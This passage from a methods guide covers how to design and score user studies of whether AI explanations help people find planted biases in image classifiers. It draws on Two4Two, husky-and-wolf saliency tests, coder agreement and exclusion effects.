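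1. Turn the hypothesis into a search phrase, such as "a photo of a giraffe and people".
2. Use CLIP, which can compare text with images, to rank the photographs of that object by how well they match the phrase.
3. Inspect up to 80 of the best matches by hand and keep the first 40 that really fit the description.
4. Calculate the detector's accuracy on these photographs and subtract it from its accuracy on a comparison sample, the 100 photographs that best match the object's name alone.

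The result is the performance gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap} = \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat{D}) - \mathrm{accuracy}(\hat{\Phi})$$

Here $\hat{D}$ is the comparison sample and $\hat{\Phi}$ is the sample that fits the hypothesis. A hypothesis counts as correct if the gap exceeds a threshold τ, which the researchers set at 20 percentage points.

The third step requires judgment. One student wrote "a photo of people feeding a giraffe", and the researchers had to decide whether a person standing next to a chewing giraffe counted. They required at least one person in the photograph, and food either in the person's hand or in the giraffe's mouth. They used the photographs the student had clicked on to check that such rules matched what the student meant. While labelling, they did not know which algorithm had produced the group or how often the detector had failed on the photographs.

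The paper illustrates the check with a detector that is 33% accurate on the photographs that fit a hypothesis and 70% accurate overall. The gap is 37 points, so the hypothesis counts as correct. With samples of 40 and 100 photographs, the 95% interval for the gap is

$$0.37 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.33 \times 0.67}{40} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.37 \pm 0.17$$

or about 20 to 54 points. Even a gap this large barely clears the threshold. With a measured gap of 25 points, the interval would run from about 7 to 43, and the hypothesis would still count as correct. The researchers accepted hypotheses with as few as 15 matching photographs, and with that number the interval around a gap of 37 points would widen to about 12 to 62. These intervals also assume random samples, but a search engine chose the photographs.

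The researchers found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 of the 180 hypotheses, so they left those 44 out of the test of correctness. This is reasonable when the data contain too few examples, but if one explanation leads people to write more uncheckable hypotheses, leaving them out makes that explanation look better than it is. A designer should report how many hypotheses were uncheckable in each group.

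The choice of photographs also affected the share of correct hypotheses. In one alternative, Johnson and colleagues compared the matching photographs with all pictures of the object instead of 100 selected ones. In another, they also changed the search to favour photographs that fitted the hypothesis better than they fitted the object's name alone. An ordinary search for "a giraffe and zebra" may return clear pictures of giraffes without any zebras.

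| Method | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Comparison with all pictures of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Changed search, same comparison | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The detector found broccoli in 88% of the 100 selected pictures but only 58% of all pictures, probably because the search tended to return clear views. If the detector was 60% accurate on the photographs that fitted a hypothesis, that would be 28 points below its accuracy on the selected pictures but 2 points above its accuracy on all pictures. The hypothesis would therefore count as correct by the original method but wrong when compared against all pictures.

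Domino ranked first and random errors last with all three methods. Domino also did significantly better than random errors at every threshold from 10 to 40 points. The performance gap is therefore more reliable for comparing explanations than for estimating what percentage of people's hypotheses are true.

### Scoring answers when the bias is planted

When researchers have planted a bias and measured the model's reliance on it, they don't need to search for images to score most answers. They need a written rubric that says which answers count. Suppose that participants see a Two4Two classifier that is more likely to answer "Stretchy" when the animal is red. The rubric could work like this:

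| Answer | Feature | Direction | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red animals are more often called Stretchy" | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| "Blue animals are more often called Stretchy" | Correct | Wrong | 0 |
| "It uses the animal's colour and its place in the picture" | Correct | Not given | 1 |
| "It uses the colours in the picture" | Unclear | Not given | 0 |
| "It goes by the general look" | None | Not given | 0 |

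The first answer earns full credit. The second and third could earn half, because both participants found the right feature without correctly saying how it affects the classifier. The fourth is hard to score because the background in Two4Two also varies from red to blue, and the classifier ignores it. Researchers need to settle such cases in the rubric before anyone reads the real answers, and pilot answers are the best way to find them.

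Recording feature and direction separately is better than storing only the total score. There are only two directions, so a participant who guesses the direction will be right half the time. If 40 people name colour and 21 of them give the right direction, they probably noticed that colour mattered but not how. An average score would mix these people with others who understood the bias completely.

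Some participants will name a feature that is not in the answer key. The researchers can test it by changing that feature in new images, as they did for the planted bias. If the model does rely on it, the answer should count as a discovery, not a false alarm. If the feature can't be changed, the researchers can at least use the performance gap to check whether the model does worse on images that have it.

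Good instructions reduce the number of vague answers. In a pilot, Johnson and colleagues let students describe errors freely, and many combined two ideas, such as a silhouetted giraffe or a giraffe with a striped animal. For the main study, they asked for a single idea that another person could quickly check against a new image. They gave "small tennis rackets" as a bad example, because "small" has no clear cutoff, and suggested "tennis rackets designed for children" instead. Asking for one idea also stops people from listing every feature they can think of, but it forces a participant who has found two biases to drop one. If a designer has planted several biases, the form can include a separate box for each idea.

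At least two people should score the answers without knowing which group each came from. Answers can reveal the group, for instance by mentioning "the highlighted part", so someone else should first replace such phrases with neutral ones. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) describes a suitable routine for coding participants' written reasons. The coders first discussed the criteria and some examples together, then worked independently, and resolved disagreements by going back to the criteria. They excluded explanations that remained ambiguous from that analysis. In a bias-discovery study, it would be better to count ambiguous answers as misses, because otherwise a group that writes mostly vague answers could get a high score from its few clear ones.

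Before resolving disagreements, the researchers should calculate how well the coders agreed. The usual statistic for two coders is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of answers on which they agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In Johnson and colleagues' test of consistency, for example, two annotators decided whether pairs of hypotheses meant the same thing. At least one annotator said yes for 48 of the 120 pairs. They disagreed on 22 pairs and agreed on the other 98, or 81.7%. If both said yes equally often, they would have agreed on 57.3% by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. That is just below 0.61, a conventional threshold for substantial agreement, even though the task sounds simple. The researchers treated a pair as synonymous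 if either annotator did, so they may have understated how much the students' hypotheses differed.

When coders often disagree, researchers should calculate the main result under both a lenient and a strict reading of the disputed answers. If an explanation helps only under the lenient reading, the evidence that it helps is weak.

### Language models as coders

Researchers increasingly use language models to code free text. The recent evidence on this practice comes from surveys and other annotation tasks, not from hypotheses about biased models, and the results vary widely.

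In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), kappa ranged from 0.36 to 0.61 depending on the prompt. Asking the model to reason step by step raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.60 when the prompt included coding instructions, but lowered it from 0.43 to 0.36 when the prompt didn't. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-5 with people at a less structured task, sorting 903 survey answers into categories they created themselves. On a scale where 1 means identical sorting, human coders agreed with each other at 0.68 and repeated runs of the model agreed at 0.76, but agreement ranged from 0.31 to 0.89. A model might therefore help sort unexpected hypotheses into themes, provided people check the result.

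Agreement between language models is not enough to validate their coding of participants' hypotheses. In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), three language models coded students' answers with a median kappa of 0.88. The researchers warn that this shows the coding was reliable, but not that people would have coded the answers the same way. Three models could all give credit for a hypothesis such as "the colours in the picture" even if human coders would not.

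Models can also make mistakes on empty answers. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) tested three older models on German survey answers and found weaknesses with replies such as "don't know" or "xxx". In a bias-discovery study, these replies come from people who did not find the bias, so a model that reads a hypothesis into them would inflate the score.

Small coding errors can change the outcome of a study. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 language models repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. A researcher could have produced a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect by choosing among models and prompt wordings. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but researchers can still try several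 prompts and keep the one that favours their explanation. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend registering the model and the prompt in advance.

Researchers can now formally test whether a model can replace a human coder. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) has at least three people code 50 to 100 items, then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining coders at least about as well as that person did. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to data in which different people coded different items. It replaces one of at least three human codes per item with the model's and tests whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works with more than two coders and with ordered scores such as partial credit. Across 18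 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of cases, or 47% with the best of several prompts for each model. About 100 items were often enough for the test.

Based on these figures, human coders are the better choice for most bias-discovery studies. If Johnson and colleagues had wanted a model to score their 180 hypotheses, three people would first have had to score about 100 of them to test the model, which might then have failed. The test is worth the effort when a study has thousands of answers.

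### A free answer first, then a list

A designer can combine the two formats by asking for free answers first and showing the list afterwards. Participants study the model's outputs, with or without explanations, and write down what they think the model relies on. Submitting this answer locks it. They then see a list of features, including some that the model ignores, and mark each as relevant or irrelevant. Without the lock, they could read "colour" on the list and add it to their free answer. Johnson and colleagues' questionnaire similarly prevented students from changing their answers about earlier groups.

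Suppose 100 people see an explanation and another 100 see only the model's outputs. In their free answers, 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second name the animal's colour. On the list, 65 in the first group and 60 in the second mark colour as relevant. The explanation has helped people think of colour, but a study that used only the list would have found almost no benefit. If the free answers had been equal and the list scores had been 70 and 50, the explanation would have helped people confirm that colour mattered once it was suggested, but not think of it themselves.

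Someone who marks colour on the list without having named it may have recognised the bias or may be guessing. False alarms on the same list help to distinguish the two. The designer must also decide whether the pictures stay visible during the second question. If they do, participants can check each feature against them, so the list no longer measures only what people had already noticed.

In the combined design, participants who have seen the list know what to look for in the next model, so only their first free answer is unprompted. The designer can collect free answers about all the models before showing any list, but participants may then have forgotten the first model by the time they reach its list. Writing a free answer can also affect how participants respond to the list, because they may defend what they have written. Scores from the list are therefore not directly comparable with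 those from a study that used only a list.

The right format depends on the claim. If the claim is that an explanation helps people discover biases they did not suspect, the free answer should be the main outcome, because real users won't have a list with the answer on it. Closed questions suit a tool for auditors who already have a list of features to check, such as age, sex and ethnicity. They also suit a comparison of many explanations when the researchers can't score thousands of written answers. In that case, a small pilot with free answers is still useful, because the mistakes people make in it can supply good wrong options for the list.

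## Choosing what the explanation is compared with

In a study on Two4Two, 90% of the people who saw counterfactual explanations correctly said that the classifier used the shape of the blocks. In another group, which saw only pictures sorted by the classifier's output, 93% gave the same answer. Without this second group, the explanations would have looked like a success.

Schuessler and colleagues complain that many user studies in machine learning have no such comparison, and give the husky-and-wolf study as an example. Without one, researchers can report that people found a bias while looking at an explanation, but not that the explanation helped them find it.

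The comparison group needs some information about the model, because people who know nothing about it can only guess, and almost any material would help them do better. In *NoMatterXAI* (2024), online workers saw explanations of two text classifiers at a time and said which was less gender-biased. The researchers tested whether these rankings were better than random guesses, and concluded that the explanations help people compare models. But the participants might have done equally well by reading the two classifiers' answers to the same texts.

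The realistic alternative to an explanation is to run the model on some inputs and look at the outputs. This is easy and requires no access to the model's internals, and it is apparently how users found the bias in Twitter's cropping algorithm. Explanations also usually appear next to the input and output. If the comparison group saw neither, researchers would credit the explanation with whatever people learned from the input and output. Schuessler and colleagues cite earlier studies in which participants relied mostly on a model's predictions, even when they had explanations.

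### Fifty pictures in order

For their baseline, Sixt and colleagues arranged 50 pictures in ten rows and five columns, sorted by the classifier's logit. The columns ran from "very certain" of one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other. An attribute the classifier doesn't use should look equally mixed in every column, while a relevant one should change from one side of the grid to the other.

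Sorting images by the classifier's certainty reveals more than labels alone. The classifier may label both a red animal and a blue one Stretchy, but if the red ones cluster in the "very certain" column, a viewer can see that colour has some influence. In the baseline group, 51 people used the classifier's certainty in their reasoning, but 14 participants couldn't understand why the classifier was unsure about an animal with an obvious leg position.

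Sixt and colleagues cut the grid from 150 pictures to 50 after pilot studies showed that participants' attention was limited.

### The 240-person comparison

In their main study, Sixt and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to the sorted grid, counterfactual explanations or concept-based explanations, with 80 in each group. After quality checks, 71, 62 and 59 people remained in these groups, respectively. All three groups saw material about the same classifier, which labelled 96.7% of its test pictures correctly.

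The classifier was an invertible neural network, which means that its calculations can also run backwards. Forwards, it turns a picture *x* into a list of numbers *z* = φ(*x*) and computes the logit as a weighted sum, *f*(*x*) = *w*ᵀ*z* + *b*. To create a counterfactual, the researchers moved *z* a step of size α in the direction of the weights and converted the result back into a picture:

$$\tilde{x} = \varphi^{-1}(z + \alpha w), \qquad f(\tilde{x}) = w^T(z + \alpha w) + b = f(x) + \alpha\, w^T w$$

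The second equation gives the exact change in the logit, so the researchers could choose α to reach any logit they wanted. Each row of the counterfactual grid showed five versions of one animal, ranging from one the model classified as Peeky with high confidence to one it classified as Stretchy with high confidence.

To make the concept-based explanations, the researchers used software to extract ten recurring patterns from the classifier's internal activations and kept the five that correlated most with the logit. Participants saw rows of five example pictures with the regions that matched a pattern highlighted.

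Everyone then judged the relevance of five attributes and wrote a short reason for each answer. Sixt and colleagues had registered predictions that counterfactuals would beat the grid, because counterfactuals show relevant features changing in isolation, and that concepts would do worse, because highlighting can't separate overlapping features.

| Correct answers | Sorted grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
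|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Shape of blocks (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| Overall | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

The paper's text gives the concept group's overall accuracy as 31.7%, but its table gives 32.2%, which matches the average across the five attributes.

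The concept group did significantly worse than the grid group (p < 0.001), with a large effect size of 0.778. The counterfactual group did not differ significantly from the grid group (p = 0.441, effect size 0.091). Both comparisons used a rank test, which doesn't assume normally distributed scores, and a correction for making two comparisons.

A non-significant difference doesn't mean the two were equally good. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the 95% interval for the 3.7-point difference would run from about −3 to +11. Counterfactuals could therefore have raised scores by about half a question out of five, or slightly lowered them.

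The overall score also combines attributes on which counterfactuals had different effects. Counterfactuals helped people recognise leg position (p < 0.001) and colour (p = 0.033), but made them worse at dismissing the background (p = 0.033). Sixt and colleagues had not registered these comparisons, though they corrected them for eight tests. People found colour the hardest bias to see in the grid, and counterfactuals raised its detection by 23 points (95% interval roughly 8 to 38). If the researchers had registered colour as the main outcome, they would have reported that counterfactuals beat the baseline. A designer who cares about one hidden bias should register it as the main outcome before collecting data.

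### Why the concepts misled people

Most people in the concept group called the background and posture relevant, and most called the colour and shape irrelevant, so the explanations influenced what they believed.

The participants' written reasons show another difficulty besides the overlap between colour and shape. Across the study, 38 people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One reasoned that if leg position mattered, the system would highlight only the legs and the nearby blocks of the spine, but at least the whole animal was highlighted in every picture. Twenty people in the concept group based their answers on how often they saw evidence for a feature. This method works badly for leg position, which has no region of its own.

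The errors about the background may have come from highlighting that spilled over the edges of the animal. The software located the concepts on a grid of only eight by eight cells, so a cell at the edge of an animal would also contain background. Sixt and colleagues did not test whether this caused the errors.

### Why the counterfactuals implicated the background

To find out why people shown counterfactuals made mistakes about the background, Sixt and colleagues trained a second network on an unbiased version of Two4Two to predict the attributes from a picture. They used it to measure how much each attribute changed along a row of counterfactuals. The average change was 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for the background.

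The background therefore changed about a tenth as much as the colour, but some participants noticed. In their written answers, 29 participants said that they saw no change in the background and considered it irrelevant. Another 21 saw a change, of whom 12 concluded that the background mattered and 9 thought the change was too small to matter.

The 12 made a reasonable mistake, since a counterfactual is supposed to show what the classifier responds to. The size of a change wasn't a reliable guide either, because shape changed more than colour even though the classifier relied more on colour. Designers can run the same measurement before recruiting participants. If a counterfactual method changes features that the model ignores, they can improve the method first or at least predict which false alarms it will cause.

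### An explanation with no information about the model

An explanation might also help people for reasons unrelated to its content. A colourful map can make a task more interesting, or make people look at each picture longer. Researchers can test for this by giving another group something that looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues tested saliency maps on 1,150 online participants in three tasks. One task was their version of the husky-and-wolf test, with 242 participants in eight groups. Six groups saw saliency maps from different methods, and a baseline group saw the pictures with only the classifier's labels. The eighth group saw maps computed without the classifier, which highlighted whatever stood out visually in a picture.

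The prediction task had three rounds, each with five pictures to study. Participants could look back at these while predicting, so the test did not depend on memory. The researchers divided each group's accuracy by the baseline group's to obtain a utility score:

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

| Husky-and-wolf test | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Utility |
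|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only (baseline) | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% | 1 |
| Uninformative map | 53.3% | 61.0% | 61.4% | 0.95 |
| Saliency (plain gradient) | 53.9% | 69.6% | 73.3% | 1.06 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7% | 75.3% | 78.0% | 1.20 |
| Occlusion | 71.0% | 75.7% | 78.1% | 1.22 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6% | 85.7% | 84.1% | 1.34 |

Grad-CAM, which builds its map from one of the network's last layers, raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than the baseline. The uninformative map produced no improvement, so the presence of a map alone can't explain these gains.

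Colin and colleagues go further and suggest that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but their evidence is thin. The uninformative map lowered average accuracy by three points, with about 30 people in each group, and the paper reports no test of that difference. In another of the three tasks, classifying leaves, the same kind of map scored 1.02.

An uninformative map can also help, depending on the task. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, 2021) asked 320 lay people to judge whether a classifier had labelled a picture correctly. Some saw only the label and the classifier's confidence. Others also saw a saliency map, three similar pictures from the training data, or a map from software that finds the most prominent object in a picture without using the classifier.

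On unaltered pictures of everyday things, people who saw only the confidence score were about four percentage points more accurate than an automatic rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold. People who saw any of the maps beat the rule by six to eight points, even when the map was one that did not depend on the classifier. Without the group that saw that map, the researchers could have concluded that people had learned something about the classifier from the saliency maps. The maps may have helped simply by pointing to the object people had to identify.

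If the model relies on the background, a control map that highlights the main object draws participants' attention away from the right answer, and the explanation being tested will look good by comparison. Researchers can instead show the control group genuine explanations of a different model, trained without the planted bias, so that the control material has the same style and level of detail. This gives the control group false information about the model, so the researchers should tell them afterwards.

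### A model without the bias

An explanation may lead people to suspect a feature whether or not the model uses it. To check this, some participants need to see a model that doesn't have the planted bias. Suppose that four groups of 100 people judge whether a classifier uses colour, and these percentages say that it does:

| | Outputs only | Outputs and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model with the colour bias | 50% | 75% |
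| Model without the colour bias | 15% | 40% |

In the first row, the explanation seems to have improved detection by 25 points. But it raised suspicion of colour by the same amount when the classifier ignored colour, so it did not help people tell the two models apart. If the last figure had been 15%, the whole gain would have reflected better detection of the bias.

Irrelevant features in a biased model partly serve this purpose. In Two4Two, the background exposed a weakness of the counterfactuals, which changed it slightly even though it was irrelevant. But people may be quicker to suspect colour than background. Counterfactuals for a classifier that ignored colour might also have changed the colour slightly, so some of the 82% who called colour relevant might have said the same about that classifier.

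*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) used a design of this kind with lay participants. Each of its eight groups had either an accurate or an inaccurate model, with either no explanation or one of three sets of explanatory tools. For a bias study, the two models should be about equally accurate on the pictures participants see. Otherwise, people could tell which model is faulty by counting its mistakes.

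Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, simulated both kinds of model. In their experiment, 59 people rated an AI that judged whether a person near railway tracks was in danger. For each decision, they saw five other pictures that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The AI appeared to be using the background, which was irrelevant, if all five pictures had the same background as the original, and to be ignoring it if the backgrounds varied. The pictures also varied in three relevant features, such as the person's distance from the tracks.

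Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They gave it 60.1 when the distance stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied, so they understood that a good AI should pay attention to distance. For the background, the ratings were 55.0 and 53.6, which were not significantly different. Only five of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points higher when the background varied, and 14 rated it at least five points lower. An instruction video had told them that too much similarity could mean the AI would fail on other pictures.

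If the researchers had tested only the AI that used the background, they could not have interpreted its average of 55. Even with the comparison, a participant may have noticed the repeated background without minding it, a problem that also affects deployment ratings. No group rated the AI from its decisions alone, so we can't tell whether the similar pictures made people more or less critical.

### Adding the explanation or replacing the baseline

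Sixt and colleagues showed 50 pictures in every condition so that all participants had the same amount of visual information, but the pictures were not equally informative. The sorted grid contained 50 different animals, while the counterfactual grid contained ten, each in five versions. The researchers did not arrange the concept group's pictures by the classifier's output, because the concepts were only loosely related to that output and they worried that linking concepts to an animal would be confusing.

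People in the concept group therefore received the explanation in place of the information in the sorted grid. Their low score shows that these concepts are a poor substitute for the grid. Someone using a concept-based tool at work could also look at the classifier's outputs, and the study doesn't show whether the concepts would add anything to them.

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers can give everyone the sorted grid and give half of them the explanation too. Correll and colleagues built up their conditions this way. The explanation group then has more to look at and could do better because its members spent longer on the task, so the baseline group should get extra pictures and the same amount of time. Replacing the grid with the explanation makes sense when researchers want to know which of the two displays to use in practice.

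The quality of the display can also affect the results. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five tools that visualise explanations for non-experts and found that changing the visual design could make a model seem less biased and increase people's trust in it. If one condition has a clearer layout than another, researchers may mistake the effect of the layout for an effect of the explanation.

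The sorted grid may have had such an advantage in Two4Two, since the researchers had refined it through many versions and about ten pilot studies. They kept the concept display close to the one its developers had published, and they acknowledge that the best interface for each method remains unknown. Colin and colleagues object to simplifying explanations for a study, because an explanation's complexity helps determine whether it is useful. Their objection is to removing content, so it doesn't rule out clear labels, a legible layout and a round of piloting for every condition.

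All groups also need to see the same model, and that model may suit one method better than another. Sixt and colleagues needed an invertible network to generate the counterfactuals. Its activations included negative numbers, so they had to replace the concept method's usual algorithm, which requires non-negative ones. *CRAFT* (2022), which introduces another concept method, argues that the restriction to non-negative numbers helps separate concepts. The concept group may therefore have seen less distinct concepts than the method usually produces. Repeating the comparison with an ordinary network would test this, but would require another way to generate the counterfactuals.

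### One condition per person

In a between-subjects study, each participant sees one condition. In a within-subjects study, each participant sees all of them, so researchers can compare people with themselves and need fewer participants. If *ρ* is the correlation between a person's scores in two conditions, the numbers needed for the same precision are related by

$$N_{\text{within}} = N_{\text{between}} \times \frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

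With a correlation of 0.5, a within-subjects study would need only 50 people instead of 200.

Testing the same people in both conditions is no use if they find the bias in the first, because they can't forget it before the second. Colin and colleagues criticise an earlier study for always showing people the same inputs first without explanations and then with them. They gave each of their own participants a single condition. Nguyen and colleagues also did this, because they thought that learning several kinds of explanation and switching between them would make the task harder.

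A designer could use two models with different biases, say colour and shape, and vary which model and which condition come first. Participants who find a colour bias in the first model will still start on the second knowing that the models have hidden faults and that colour is worth checking, and they may report colour again even though the second model doesn't use it.

Varying the order doesn't remove this problem if one condition teaches people more than the other. Suppose 50% of people find the bias with the grid and 70% with the explanation when each comes first. Among people who have already used the other display, 65% find it with the grid and 72% with the explanation. Averaged over both orders, the explanation's advantage is 13.5 points, although it was 20 points for people who were new to the task. Researchers should therefore report the results from each participant's first condition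 separately, and include enough participants to draw a conclusion from those results alone.

Within-subjects designs work better when each trial has its own answer. Students in Johnson and colleagues' study could describe groups of errors from two algorithms and a random baseline because each group contained different errors. Müller and Klausing could vary the background from trial to trial because they asked participants to rate each decision rather than form a hypothesis about the AI as a whole. Randomly assigning each participant to a single condition is safer for a question about the whole model, such as "Which features does this model use?"

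The groups should also take part at the same time. Sixt and colleagues tested the sorted grid in two studies, and overall accuracy was 73.4% in the first and 80.8% in the second. That difference is twice the gap between the grid and the counterfactuals. If they had saved money by comparing the counterfactual group with the first study's participants, the gap would have been 11 points and probably significant. They had stated in advance that they would not use the earlier data.

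*CRAFT* appears to have reused the baseline results of Colin and colleagues. It tested concepts with their husky-and-wolf procedure, and its baseline figures match theirs to the decimal. A difference between the samples could not easily explain an effect as large as *CRAFT*'s main result, but it would make a smaller effect doubtful. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task at about $50, so a new baseline group would have been cheap.

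### Whether plain inspection is still hard to beat

On the husky-and-wolf test, explanations clearly helped people predict the classifier's answers. People who saw the concepts from *CRAFT* with maps of where they appeared reached 91% to 97% accuracy, for a utility score of 1.53. The score was 1.38 for people who saw the concepts alone, slightly above the score for Grad-CAM.

This result differs sharply from the concept group's failure on Two4Two. Snow is easier to highlight and name than the features of an abstract animal, and participants here had to predict labels, not say which features were irrelevant. The explanations were also compared with a weaker baseline. The baseline group saw 15 pictures with the classifier's labels, but the pictures weren't sorted by confidence as they were in Two4Two. Sorting would probably have put most of the snowy pictures on one side, and more people might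 have noticed the snow.

Explanations did not help in Colin and colleagues' third task, which used photographs of two kinds of fox that the classifier often confused. None of the six saliency methods beat the baseline, and CRAFT scored 0.87. The researchers suggest that people learned which parts of a photograph the classifier relied on but not what it detected there. The maps tended to be less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, concludes that saliency maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not to understand models in complex ones.

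Recent studies have not overturned the Two4Two result. Müller and Klausing had no group that saw only the AI's decisions. Correll and colleagues had a plain baseline but compared it with trust junk, not with an explanation meant to reveal the bias. The sorted grid is therefore still a strong alternative to explanations for features that overlap, though the evidence comes from only one classifier and two explanation methods. Sixt and colleagues have published their pictures, model and questionnaire, and estimate that testing one more explanation against the grid would cost about £1,400.

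## Keeping the task manageable and the answers reliable

Before answering questions about bias, participants in the Two4Two study had to learn about two invented animals, a classifier and an unfamiliar kind of explanation. Anyone who misunderstood one of these might answer wrongly even if the explanation was good. Sixt and colleagues worked hard to prevent this, and their procedure is still a useful example, although it predates chatbots.

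### One participant's half hour

Participants in the main study came from Prolific, a platform where people take part in research for pay. All were fluent in English, had a degree and had at least 90% of their previous work approved. None had taken part in the pilots.

A participant first watches a professionally narrated video about Peeky and Stretchy, reads a summary of it and marks statements as true or false. If she fails, she can rewatch the video and try again, but a second failure ends her participation. The next video, with its own summary and test, covers machine learning and bias. The last one teaches her to read the explanations her group will see. Each video lasts less than four minutes.

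Each participant studies the explanations, says whether each of five attributes is relevant or irrelevant to the system, and justifies every answer briefly in full sentences. The researchers registered some automatic exclusions in advance, for people who skip a video, use a screen smaller than a tablet's, or answer the attribute questions in under 30 seconds.

Participants earned an average of £11.45 an hour, including a bonus of £0.40 per correct answer. The UK minimum wage at the time was £8.91. The registered payment for the main study was £4.50 plus the bonus, so a session probably took about half an hour. A designer also needs to budget for people who fail a test twice, who in this study received £0.50, £1.75 or £3.50 depending on how far they had got.

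The researchers made the tutorial examples from Two4Two pictures but gave them different biases from those in the study. If a tutorial had shown a classifier that relied on colour, participants would have known to check colour, and the study would have tested whether they remembered the tutorial.

The tutorial examples were also idealised, which may have led participants to expect complete and consistent highlighting in the real explanations. Nobody tested whether this happened, but a designer could include one example with incomplete or inconsistent highlighting as a precaution.

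### The price of reliable answers

Sixt and colleagues revised the design over more than ten pilot studies. They still lost many participants in the two studies they reported:

| | First study (grid only) | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Excluded during the study | 63 | 145 |
| Completed | 50 | 240 |
| Excluded after completing | 7 | 48 |
| Kept | 43 | 192 |

The researchers kept only half of the 385 people in the main comparison. They spent about £5,000, including pilots and software licences, or £21 for each of the 235 participants they kept. They estimate that repeating both studies would cost about £2,500 without the licences, which suggests that roughly half of the money went on preparation and software.

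### When exclusions favour one explanation

Removing people who misunderstood the task can distort a comparison if one explanation is harder to understand than another. Suppose each group starts with 50 careful and 50 careless people, and 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones find the bias with either explanation. The comprehension test for the easy explanation removes nobody, so that group scores 50%. The test for the hard explanation removes 40 of the careless people, and 42 of the remaining 60 find the bias, a score of 70%. The hard explanation looks 20 points better, although the two are equally helpful.

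Something similar could have happened in the Two4Two comparison. After reading the written answers, the researchers excluded 11% of the people who saw the sorted grid, 23% of those who saw counterfactuals and 26% of those who saw concepts. If the groups had been alike, differences this large would arise about 5% of the time. The researchers did not report how many of the 145 earlier exclusions came from each group. They replaced those people until every group had 80 completed responses, so the equal group sizes hide any difference at that stage.

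If the 48 people excluded later had all scored 50%, as they would by guessing, the averages for everyone who finished would be 77.3% for the grid, 76.7% for counterfactuals and 36.9% for concepts. Counterfactuals would lose their small lead over the grid, but concepts would still be far behind. The researchers could replace this rough estimate with the real scores, because these 48 people answered all the questions.

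Deciding whom to exclude also took judgment. Two annotators looked for copied answers and signs that a participant had seriously misunderstood the instructions, then marked each participant as "include", "unsure" or "exclude". Their agreement was moderate in the first study (a kappa of 0.545) and somewhat better in the second (0.643). However, a participant who was confused by the concepts might seem to have misunderstood the instructions, and excluding that person removes evidence that the explanation is confusing.

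It is safest to exclude people before assigning them to a group. Everyone can take the tests on the animals and the classifier first, because these are the same for all groups. After assignment, the designer should keep everyone in at least one version of the analysis and count people who fail the test on their explanation as not having found the bias. If a quarter of an explanation's users fail that test after a four-minute lesson, the result is worth reporting. The annotators should not know which explanation a participant saw.

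### Teaching people to look for tendencies

Comprehension tests don't catch every misunderstanding. The participants who dismissed colour because there were blue animals of both types had passed all the tests. They expected every picture to fit a hypothesis, so a few exceptions were enough for them to reject it.

The mistake is easy to understand from the classifier's arithmetic. Suppose an animal's legs alone give it a logit of 2.5 in favour of Stretchy, and its blue colour moves the logit 0.9 towards Peeky. These are roughly the median changes the researchers measured for the two attributes. The combined logit is 1.6, so the classifier still answers "Stretchy", but its confidence falls from 92% to 83%. One participant in the counterfactual group came close to the idea that colour can influence the classifier without changing its answer, writing that Peekies were more likely to be blue but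 that this was not always true.

A tutorial can teach the idea with a feature that the study doesn't ask about. In Two4Two, this could be the animal's position in the picture. The tutorial video could show 20 pictures that an imaginary classifier labelled Peeky and 20 that it labelled Stretchy. The animal is on the left in 14 of the Peeky pictures and in 6 of the Stretchy ones. The narrator explains that this pattern suggests the classifier uses position, despite the exceptions in both groups.

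The tutorial also needs an example of a feature that doesn't matter. Among the same animals, 11 Peekies and 9 Stretchies could be in the upper half of the picture, a difference that often happens by chance. Without this example, people might learn to call every slight imbalance a bias. The comprehension test could include a false statement such as "The system can't be using position, because it labelled some animals on the left Stretchy."

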